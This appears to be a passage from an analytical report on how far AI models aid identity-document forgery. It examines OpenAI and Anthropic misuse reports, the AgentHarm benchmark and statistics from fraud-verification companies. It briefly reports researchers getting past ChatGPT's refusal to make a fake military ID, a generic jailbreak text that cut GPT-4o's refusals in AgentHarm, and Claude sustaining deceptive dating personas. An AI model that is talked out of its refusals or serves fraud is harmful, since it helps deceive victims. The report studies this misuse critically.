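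Accounts also differ on the picture's purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Forged Military IDs Used in North Korean Phishing Attack* says the images helped to lure victims into clicking a malicious link. But in the sequence Genians describes, the picture reached the computer only after the recipient had opened the disguised file. That was too late to persuade anyone to open it, but showing the draft the recipient expected could have kept them from becoming suspicious.

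This is a much lower standard than a bank's check. The card did not need a valid number, a matching face or convincing security printing, because the recipient believed they were looking at a draft. The hackers also had other decoys that served the same purpose. According to Genians, these included a report on North Korean inflation and a parliamentary investigation report, and an attack in February with closely related code posed as an article submission. ChatGPT may have saved the hackers some time in an image editor, but the attack did not depend on it.

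ChatGPT refused when the firm's researchers asked it for a military ID, but Lee reports that they got around the refusal. The number of attempts the hackers needed and the number of victims are unknown. Lee lists journalists, researchers and human rights activists among the targets, but Genians links those groups to an earlier wave of emails in June, which used fake security alerts instead of an ID card.

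### Fake lawyers and false job applicants

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, "False Witness", that used forged credentials in a similar way. The scammers, who very likely worked from Cambodia, posed as lawyers and US officials who could recover money that people had lost to earlier scams. They created content for at least six fake law firms and charged victims fees in advance. They used ChatGPT to make a New York State Bar Association membership card and false attorney registration records. According to The Atlantic, the card came from an older image model than the one its reporter tested in 2026.

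However, the scammers mostly used ChatGPT for translation, and only some of the accounts made false documents. OpenAI found signs that individual victims lost thousands of dollars but could not verify this, and it did not estimate how much the card contributed to any losses. Anyone could have exposed the fake, however good it looked, by checking the state's list of licensed attorneys.

OpenAI does not present these forgeries as a new capability. For the scams and influence campaigns in its report, it concluded that using AI to produce the material probably did not determine how well an operation did, and that other factors, such as the popularity of the accounts that posted it, mattered more. In a separate account of scams it had banned over one year, OpenAI wrote that all of them used AI mainly "as a scaling and efficiency tool". OpenAI based neither statement on a comparison with scammers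 who had no AI, but both are consistent with what the people using the accounts asked for.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who applied for remote technology jobs under invented names, in a pattern that resembled known North Korean schemes. They used ChatGPT to write résumés automatically for different personas. They also researched software that could help them get past live video identity checks. OpenAI could not determine whether any of this worked.

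In a case from the 2026 report, users whose accounts probably originated in China said they were novices and asked for simple instructions for installing live face-swap software. ChatGPT answered with information from the software's public website and documentation. OpenAI found no evidence that the users deceived anyone with the software, and the report does not mention a bank or liveness check. The case still suggests that a general-purpose model may help a beginner use a specialist face-swap tool, even if the model cannot swap faces live itself. Image tests cannot detect this kind of uplift. The baseline is a novice reading the same public instructions alone, who might take longer or fail.

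Anthropic (2025) made a much stronger claim about North Korean remote workers who used its model, Claude. It judged that AI had removed the need for years of elite training, because people who seemed unable to write basic code or professional English were holding engineering jobs. The claim is that AI gave these workers new abilities, but mostly the ability to do the job. Of the activity that Anthropic categorized, 90% was programming and 10% was interview preparation. Claude also helped invent backgrounds and career histories, but the report does not describe it forging an identity document.

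Anthropic inferred the workers' dependence on Claude from the questions they asked, and nobody observed the same workers without it. Some of the questions were very basic, which makes the inference plausible, but people who ask an assistant for everything may be able to do some of it themselves.

Anthropic reported that someone had launched a working "synthetic identity service" with Claude's help on various parts of the service's infrastructure. This case is the least informative, although it sounds the most relevant. Synthetic identities combine real and invented personal details, so such a service might or might not supply document images. The report lists the same techniques, word for word, for this service and for a shop selling stolen credit cards, which looks like an editing mistake. As a result, readers can't tell what Claude contributed.

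### What developers cannot see

A developer can report only the misuse it detects on its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya raises this problem in a note on Anthropic's reports, and adds that more sophisticated criminals may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring. The note also cites Anthropic's finding that 67.3% of 832 accounts had used AI to write malware. That percentage describes only the accounts Anthropic found, and would change if the company got better at recognizing fraud.

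AI companies are probably more likely to detect long, elaborate operations than brief ones. OpenAI observed that the false job applicants had exposed themselves more by using AI at every step, since the company could then see most of their workflow. Someone who makes one picture of a driver's license and never returns leaves far less evidence. Each company may see only part of even a large operation. A network of fake dating apps that Anthropic described in September 2026 used Claude for conversation, another company's model to edit profile pictures, and a third model to suggest replies.

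Counts of published cases are therefore almost useless for estimating how common the misuse is. Suppose 20% of AI-assisted forgers use a given company's model, and the company detects 10% of those and publishes half of the cases it finds. Ten published cases would then imply 1,000 forgers. If instead 5% used the model and the company detected 2% of those, the same ten cases would imply 20,000. Better detection could also increase the number of published cases without any rise in misuse.

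The published cases are also not a random sample of what companies detect. Anthropic prefers to publish novel cases, which could make misuse look more inventive than it usually is. Outside investigators have a different bias. Genians found the military ID because it was investigating malware, and it would not have come across a forged license that someone uploaded to a bank.

### AgentHarm

Benchmarks avoid the selection problem by giving every model the same tasks. *AgentHarm* (2024), an early benchmark for agents by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, and rewordings that bring the total to 440. Each task requires several steps with simulated tools, such as a web search or an email account, so no real person can be harmed. In one task, the agent has to find and contact a seller of fake passports. This tests whether the agent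 will help someone buy a forgery, not whether it can make one.

The benchmark records how often a model refuses and its "harm score", the average share of each task's requirements that it completes. Refusal rates ranged from about 1% to about 85% across the models tested. GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the tasks and had a harm score of 48.4%. When the researchers added a generic text designed to defeat safeguards, its refusal rate fell to 13.6% and its harm score rose to 72.7%. Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that leading models complied with malicious requests surprisingly often, and that models could still carry out the steps competently after their safeguards were defeated.

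These scores are weak evidence of how agents would perform against identity checks. Only about ten of the original tasks involve fraud, and the simulated tools lack the defenses of a bank's systems. The models date from 2024, and later ones differ in both ability and safety training, so the scores can't be applied to the agents of late 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves out fraud, so it does not require a newer test of this kind.

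The tasks in AgentHarm are openly malicious, but a fraudster's requests may look ordinary. In the dating-app network, a more recent case of actual misuse, Anthropic found that Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges it sampled, because the instructions resembled those of a normal companion app and no single conversation revealed the deception. In a malware case in the same report, Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were plainly malicious. The two cases involve different harms and are not a controlled comparison. Still, a high refusal rate on openly criminal tasks could easily overstate how well a model resists fraud carried out through innocent-looking requests.

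### How agents could lower the cost of fraud

An agent could reduce the work involved in fraud without making better images. Someone who submits many applications also has to organize personal details, fill in forms, answer messages and keep track of the results. OnlyFake had already automated most of the work of making the document, so an agent may save the most work on these other tasks.

The effect depends on how often the fakes pass. The table shows the average cost per accepted image, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of acceptance. It uses the same invented figures as the earlier examples, a $15 image that passes 10% of the time and a $1 image that passes 0.5% of the time.

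| Labor cost per attempt | Cost per acceptance, $15 image | Cost per acceptance, $1 image |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $250 | $2,200 |
| $1 | $160 | $400 |
| $0 | $150 | $200 |

Cutting the labor cost from $10 to $1 saves 36% with the better image and 82% with the worse one. Labor matters most when an attacker needs many attempts for each success, so agents would help most with cheap fakes that usually fail. This could matter for general-purpose models, whose images may be free but unreliable. Cheaper labor would not help against a service that rejects every fake.

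The dating-app network shows how much labor AI can save. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 people. If we assume that a person needs 30 seconds per message, writing them all would take nearly 20,000 hours, the full-time work of about 245 people over those two weeks. The operators probably would not have hired that many people, so this is an estimate of the work Claude did, not the money it saved.

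The same network's operators still recruited real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to handle live video calls and other interactions that Claude could not perform. The calls were meant to convince users that the people in the dating app were real, much as a liveness check is meant to convince a bank. This is only indirect evidence about liveness checks, because a dating app is not an identity check and the operators may have had no interest in face-swap software.

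Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm a criminal causes with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. It attributes the network's scale to Claude and says the operators used no novel techniques. This fits the labor-saving argument well, but Anthropic had no similar network operating without AI for comparison.

Several things could reduce the saving from using agents in identity fraud. Device checks and searches for near-identical documents work better as the number of attempts grows. An agent also costs money to run and makes mistakes that someone has to notice. If it runs on a commercial model, the developer may see the whole operation and close the account.

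No published study appears to have measured how much time agents save people who try to defeat identity checks. The misuse reports lack a baseline, AgentHarm records completed steps instead of hours saved, and Mai and colleagues tested text models on identity theft without having anyone attempt a fraud. *Agents That Edit Documents* compared agents with a control, but only for editing financial PDFs, which is one part of the work. A study would need to measure the hours a person spends per accepted submission, with and without an agent. A trial of uplift from images could also record those hours.

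## What fraud statistics show

If general-purpose models help forgers a lot, identity fraud should be rising, and many headlines report that it is. Their figures come from official bodies, which mostly count complaints, cases and losses, and from verification companies, which count the attempts they detect. Neither count includes fakes that pass and are never discovered.

### Complaints, cases and losses

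The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime from the public in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) puts the reported losses at $20.877 billion and notes that the FBI's annual report had a section on AI for the first time. That section covers 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total) and $893 million in losses (4.3% of the total).

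The FBI's $893 million loss figure covers complaints that "contained references to" AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, so it depends on what victims noticed or suspected. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI said the figures could be too low. They could also include scams that victims wrongly blamed on AI. Investment scams account for $632 million of the losses, about 71%, and mainly deceive people rather than identity checks.

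The FBI lists identification documents among the things scammers make with AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), but press accounts of the report give no separate count for them. Such a count would be hard to get from the public, because someone whose name a forger used to open an account rarely sees the forged document and can't tell the FBI how the forger made it.

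In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) warned banks that criminals were using generative AI to make identity documents, photographs and videos that defeat customer checks. According to the summary of the alert in Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026*, criminals had opened accounts with identities that appeared to be AI-made and used the accounts to launder the proceeds of other fraud. The alert is good evidence that this was happening, but it doesn't show how often. FinCEN's analysis of 2021 found that banks and similar institutions had filed about 1.3 million identity-related reports of suspicious activity, covering about $201 billion, so identity fraud was already a huge problem before chatbots could generate images of passports.

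The most useful official series comes from the UK, where members of Cifas, a not-for-profit fraud-prevention service, file cases in a shared database. They filed a record 444,000-plus cases of all kinds in 2025, 6% more than in 2024 (Cifas, *Fraudscape 2026*, 2026), but identity fraud fell by 3% to about 242,000 cases (Biometric Update, *Identity fraud makes up over half of record UK incidents in 2025*). Identity fraud then rose by 9% in the first half of 2026, to nearly 130,000 cases (Cifas, *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud*, 2026). Cifas pointed to growing use of manipulated documents and AI impersonation but did not report how many cases involved them, according to Sumsub (2026).

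Loss totals are even less relevant to the question. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, counted £1.28 billion stolen through payment fraud in 2025, according to Payment Expert (2026). Consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses to the US Federal Trade Commission that year, 27% more than in 2024 (Apetrei, 2026, *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*). Neither total separates fraud that needed a fake document from fraud that didn't. Europol and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, don't appear to publish counts of AI-made identity documents.

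### What verification companies count

Companies that check documents and faces for other businesses see the fakes directly, and several publish yearly reports. These include Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud* (November 2026) and Veriff's *Identity Fraud Report 2027* (November 2026). Sumsub (2025) summarizes its own annual report, and LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026) publishes a similar figure for new accounts.

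| Source | What it counts | Out of | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrust | Detected document fraud | Documents checked (implied) | September 2025 to August 2026 | 2.5%, down from 3.1% |
| Entrust | Detected deepfakes | No denominator | Same | Up 165% |
| Veriff | Attempts declined for suspected fraud | All attempts | 2026 | 3.7%, down from 3.8% |
| Sumsub | Detected identity fraud | Verification checks (implied) | 2025 | 2.2%, down from 2.6% |
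| Shufti | Attempts confirmed as fraud | Requests from crypto businesses | January to June 2026 | 22.49% |
| LexisNexis Risk Solutions | Fraud attacks | New account creations | 2025 | 1 in 11 |

None of these figures measures successful fraud or money lost. The three companies that compare their overall rate with the previous year's all report a fall, though Veriff's is negligible. A fall is reassuring only if detection stayed equally good, because a fake that fools the software counts as a genuine customer. A model that made forgeries much better could therefore lower the recorded fraud rate.

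The levels of fraud that companies report are not comparable either. For cryptocurrency businesses alone, Sumsub reports a fraud rate of 2.2%, Entrust 5.8% and Shufti 22.49%. The figures cover different periods, but crypto fraud can hardly have varied tenfold between them, so the gap must come mainly from differences in the companies' customers, definitions and software. Shufti cautions in its press release *Crypto Records the Highest Share of Remote Onboarding Fraud at 22.49%* (2026) that such a rate reflects both the attacks and businesses' controls against them.

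Only a small part of the 22.49% involves AI. Altered documents make up 10.10 percentage points, failures to prove liveness 3.84, and replays and screenshots 3.16. "AI and deepfake images", which covers both faces and documents, makes up 2.62 points, or about 12% of the total. Shufti says it counted only confirmed fraud but doesn't explain how it confirmed it. The liveness failures could include genuine users, since some systems reject many of them in dim light.

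### The share of fake documents made with AI

The most relevant figure comes from Sumsub, which reports that AI-assisted documents rose from 0% of the fake documents it detected in 2024 to 2% in 2025, "driven by tools such as ChatGPT, Grok, and Gemini". Fraud attempts made up 2.2% of Sumsub's checks. If all of them had involved a fake document, about one check in 2,300 would have included an AI-assisted one. The true figure must be lower, because many attempts involve no fake document.

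The timing fits the arrival of capable image models, but Sumsub doesn't explain how it recognized AI assistance or linked it to particular products. The 0% for 2024 is also suspicious, because OnlyFake's operator said he had used AI for faces and backgrounds, and his site was selling images into that year. Either Sumsub saw almost none of them, or it didn't count that kind of use. In its release, Sumsub also calls the same 2% both "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated". An AI-made portrait on an old template would fit "AI-assisted" much better.

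The 2% could be too low if AI-made documents are harder to catch. In an invented example, criminals submit 10,000 fakes, and 500 (5%) are AI-made. If the software catches 90% of the ordinary fakes but only 35% of the AI-made ones, it finds 8,550 ordinary fakes and 175 AI-made ones. The company would then report an AI share of 2% instead of 5%. The 2% would be too high if AI-made documents were easier to catch, as Entrust argued after Musielak's ChatGPT passport.

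Other companies' figures don't settle this. Fintech News Switzerland cites the 2% alongside Veriff's finding that digitally presented media was 300% more likely to be AI-generated or altered in 2025 than in 2024. The finding is given without a starting level, so the rise could be from 0.5% to 2% or from 10% to 40%. Veriff also describes its deepfake figures as calibrated estimates, not absolute counts. It classifies 62.9% of fraudulent documents as fabricated from scratch, but that category includes any method of fabrication, and the report doesn't say what share involved AI.

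### How detections can double while attacks stay the same

A company's count depends on three quantities:

*detections = checks performed × share that are attacks × share of attacks detected*

Attackers directly control only the second of these. In an invented example, criminals submit 2,000 fakes a year, half to customers of one verification company and half to customers of its competitor.

| Situation | Attacks the company receives | Share detected | Detections |
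|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Second year, with a better detector | 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
| Second year, after winning the competitor's customers | 2,000 | 40% | 800 |

In both second-year cases the company could truthfully announce a 100% increase in detected fraud, although criminals had done nothing new.

Something similar appears to have happened with injection attacks. Entrust reports that their number rose by 224% in a year but their rate by only 40%. If the rate means attacks per check, checks must have grown about 2.3-fold, and that growth explains more of the increase than any change in the attackers' behavior. Entrust gives no such rate for deepfakes. If the checks that could reveal a deepfake also grew 2.3-fold, the 165% rise in deepfakes would be a rise of about 15% per check.

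Entrust's deepfake figures are also hard to reconcile across years. The company counted one deepfake every three minutes in 2026, or about 175,000 a year. A 165% rise implies about 66,000 the year before. Yet for 2024 Entrust had reported one every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake attacks now occur every five minutes, Entrust report warns*. Either detected deepfakes fell by more than a third in 2025 and then rose sharply, or Entrust changed what it counted. The reported rate rose by about 67% from 2024 to 2026.

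A new type of detection can also reveal attacks that were already happening. Smile ID, an African verification company, says that signals from its mobile software, not image analysis alone, triggered nearly 90% of the fraud blocks it made in 2025, according to Africa Business' *AI Driving Unprecedented Fraud Scale and Sophistication* (2026). A company that added such signals this year would find many attempts it used to miss.

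Rejections lead to more attempts, which are also counted. Veriff found that after 55% of fraud declines, someone tried the same document again within 90 days. In one case, fraudsters made 94 attempts at a single business using variations of one real document. A stricter service might therefore record more fraud from the same number of people.

A change in customer mix can lower a fraud rate as well as raise it. Entrust found document fraud in 1.7% of checks in Europe and 5.7% in the Americas. A company with 65% of its checks in Europe and 35% in the Americas would record 3.1% overall, and with an 80–20 split it would record 2.5%. These figures match Entrust's global rates for 2025 and 2026. The splits are invented and leave out Asia, but they show that the global rate could have fallen without any change in either region's rate.

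Changes in how fraud is graded are harder to spot. Entrust classed about 2% of document fraud as "medium sophistication" in 2025 and 39% in 2026, which its press release describes as a twentyfold surge (Entrust, 2026). Forgers may have improved, but such a large jump in one year could equally come from new grading rules or from software that detects more. The report doesn't discuss either possibility.

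### Forecasts of rapid growth

Shufti forecasts that "document deepfakes" will rise by 3,892% in 2026, to about 40 times their 2025 level. It projected the full-year figure from its data for January to May. Biometric Update's *Shufti forecasts 39X more deepfake ID documents attacks this year* described document deepfakes as "exploding". They were the smallest of Shufti's four categories of AI fraud in 2025, with 11.9% of the total.

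The forecast's main weakness is that Shufti doesn't publish the counts behind it, so a few busy fraud rings could be responsible for the increase. The company reports that reuse of the same fraudulent document accounts for 65.68% of the links it found between separate fraudulent attempts. The extrapolation to a full year is a smaller problem. If Shufti had detected 100 document deepfakes in 2025, the forecast would imply about 1,660 in the first five months of 2026. Even with none for the rest of the year, the count would be more than 16 times as high as in 2025, so something in Shufti's data clearly changed a great deal.

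Shufti's later report attributes 80.10% of AI-enabled fraud in the first half of 2026 to deepfake documents. This matches the forecast but does not independently confirm it, because the figure covers January to May, according to the report's references, and the forecast was based on the same months. The shares for synthetic identities and face swaps match the forecast too. The 80.10% is also consistent with the 11.9% for 2025, although an editing note in a copy of the report says it "does not reconcile". If total AI fraud grows by 495% and document deepfakes by 3,892%, as Shufti forecast, documents will make up about 80% of the new total.

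By the same arithmetic, live video deepfakes, the fourth category, were on course to fall by about 15%, although Shufti writes that all four categories are climbing. Shufti left this category out of its 2026 projections, saying that only five months of data were available, but it projected the other three from the same five months.

The plus signs in Shufti's charts are also easy to misread. "+173" for synthetic identities means a level of 173 compared with 100 in 2025, or a 73% rise, as Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* reported.

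The biggest problem is probably the definition of a document deepfake. The definition in Shufti's later report includes genuine documents with a swapped photo or changed data, as well as reprinted templates. Forgers have made all of these for decades without AI. If Shufti began counting ordinary alterations as deepfakes in 2026, that alone could explain most of the jump.

Full-year data don't exist yet, but other companies' figures give the forecast little support. A 40-fold increase from Sumsub's 2% would by itself produce AI-made documents equal to about 80% of all fakes detected in 2025. Entrust's customers saw no increase on that scale in the year to August 2026, when Entrust's document fraud rate fell to the lowest level in its report's eight-year history.

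A surge in digital forgeries in Entrust's data has since reversed. In 2024 the company reported a 244% rise in these forgeries, which it defines as altered images of genuine documents. They made up 57% of document fraud, and press coverage presented this as a shift away from physical fakes. Combining Entrust's published shares with its overall fraud rates gives the approximate number of each kind per 10,000 documents checked.

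| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document fraud rate | about 4.5% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Digital forgeries, share of fraud | 57.5% | 34.8% | 28.4% |
| Digital forgeries per 10,000 documents | about 255 | about 110 | about 70 |
| Physical counterfeits, share of fraud | 32.3% | 46.7% | 61.1% |
| Physical counterfeits per 10,000 documents | about 145 | about 145 | about 155 |

Detected digital forgeries fell by more than 70% over the two years in which ChatGPT and Gemini became able to make plausible documents. Physical counterfeits hardly changed, so they now dominate mainly because digital forgeries declined. But if someone prints an AI-made image on a card and photographs it, the result would probably count as a physical counterfeit, so these categories don't show which tool made the image.

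Shufti cites a Deloitte estimate that generative AI could enable up to $40 billion of fraud losses in the US by 2027, compared with $12.3 billion in 2023. Deloitte is clearly measuring something different from the FBI, since its 2023 figure is already almost 14 times the FBI's 2025 total of $893 million.

### Before and after two model releases

OpenAI released the image generator behind Musielak's passport in March 2025 and the much stronger ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. If such models had a large and immediate effect, identity fraud might jump after each release. The Cifas series allows a rough test of this. The first-half counts for 2024 and 2025 come from Which?'s *ID fraud is on the rise* and RegTech Analyst's *AI drives record surge in UK identity fraud cases*. The second-half counts are inferred from the annual figures.

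| Half-year | Identity fraud cases | Release |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | more than 127,000 | |
| July to December 2024 | about 122,000 (inferred) | |
| January to June 2025 | more than 118,000 | March 2025 |
| July to December 2025 | about 124,000 (inferred) | |
| January to June 2026 | nearly 130,000 | April 2026 |

The first release covered a half-year with about 7% fewer cases than the same months of 2024. RegTech Analyst nonetheless attributed a "record surge" in identity fraud to AI, although the record was for fraud cases of all kinds.

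Cases rose in the first half of 2026, but the increase had begun in the second half of 2025, and only the last two or three months of the period came after the April release. The products involved aren't clear evidence of forged documents either. Identity fraud involving plastic cards rose by 33% to 59,747 cases, according to Payment Expert, while cases involving bank accounts fell by 7%. Card cases rose by about 15,000, which was more than the total rise in identity fraud, so cases involving all other products combined fell.

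Other fraud series don't match the timing of the releases any better. Veriff's rate barely moved between 2025 and 2026. Africa Business' *Africa Becomes Global iGaming Fraud Hotspot as AI-Driven Identity Fraud Surges* (2026) reports Sumsub's finding that fraud rates in online gambling rose by nearly 18% in a year. However, Sumsub's data end in March 2026, before Images 2.0 was released.

This is weak evidence against an effect. Criminals may take months to adopt a new tool, banks may take months to discover a fraud, and a short burst would not show up in half-yearly totals. An effect on forged documents could also be hard to notice in a total that includes every kind of impersonation. If AI-made documents are 2% of fakes, as Sumsub reports, doubling them would add only 2% to the number of fakes.

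A close match would not prove causation either. Other companies released image models in the same period, data breaches supplied more stolen identities, and verification companies updated their detectors, partly in response to the same releases. An improved detector introduced soon after a new model would produce the same jump in detected fakes as a wave of new fakes.

A verification company could run a better test by comparing fraud at services that a new image model should affect with fraud at services that it shouldn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fraud rate rose from 2% to 3% at services that accept uploaded pictures of documents, and from 1% to 1.8% at services that read a passport's chip. The general trend would account for 0.8 percentage points of the first increase, and the model might explain the other 0.2. The company would also have to run the same detector on submissions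 from before and after the model's release. Even then, forgers might move from services that read chips to services that accept pictures, which would exaggerate the difference. No verification company appears to have published such a comparison.

### Whether AI adds fraud or replaces older methods

The companies disagree about what their figures mean. In October 2026, Socure, a US identity-verification company, argued that AI may be drawing in people who would not otherwise commit fraud. Socure also sees AI expanding consumer fraud, with offenders targeting more businesses (Singal, 2026, *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones*). Drawing in new offenders would be uplift for novices, but Socure would need a baseline to show it, and someone new to one company's records may already have committed fraud elsewhere.

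Digital IT News' *AU10TIX Report Finds AI Identity Fraud Surpassing Forgery* presents AI as having overtaken traditional methods. This is hard to reconcile with Sumsub's 2% unless "AI identity fraud" covers much more than documents. It may well, since AI seems to play a larger part in faking faces. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) linked deepfakes to one in five attempts at biometric fraud.

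More of the data supports the case for older methods. Physical counterfeits are the largest category in Entrust's figures, and criminals often don't need to forge anything. Singal reports that Socure itself found offenders who exploit genuine identities. Socure's *Fraudsters are Changing the Playbook* (2026) describes organized groups that maintain identities for long periods to give them a credible history, which a better passport image can't provide.

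Much fraud also happens after the document check. Account takeovers make up 52% of the fraud Entrust sees in banking, and Smile ID recorded more than five times as many fraud attempts at login and other later checks as at account opening. The World Economic Forum (2025), discussing Sumsub's data, notes that fraud with payment methods now exceeds fraud with identity documents. SC Media reports that fraud by customers using their own identities was the largest type in the LexisNexis data, at 38% of incidents.

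Both readings can be partly true. Veriff estimates that 31% of fraudulent documents began as a real person's ID, apparently excluding cases the company couldn't classify. Someone could use a general-purpose model to put a new face on such a document, and the result would involve both a stolen identity and an AI-assisted forgery.

Each company also tends to emphasize the problem its products address. Veriff, which sells a way to link attempts across businesses, built its report around reused identities. Entrust, which sells repeated checks on existing customers, stresses fraud against established accounts. Sumsub sells document checks, and in a 2025 release reproduced in Financial IT's *Fraudsters Turning to EU and from Traditional Forgery to AI-Generated Docs*, its head of AI urged companies like OpenAI to strengthen their safeguards. These interests influence which figures reach the headlines,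 though they don't make the figures wrong.

For document images, the published figures support the second reading, at least through 2025. They are much less informative about models released since then, because nobody appears to have published a 2026 figure comparable to Sumsub's 2%. Even a sharp rise in that share would not by itself show that AI had added to fraud. If the number of AI-made documents rose from 20 to 200 while the total number of fakes stayed at 1,000, forgers would mostly have changed tools. If the 180 extra documents instead raised the total to 1,180, AI would probably have added to fraud. Telling these cases apart requires a count of all fakes, including the ones that pass the checks.
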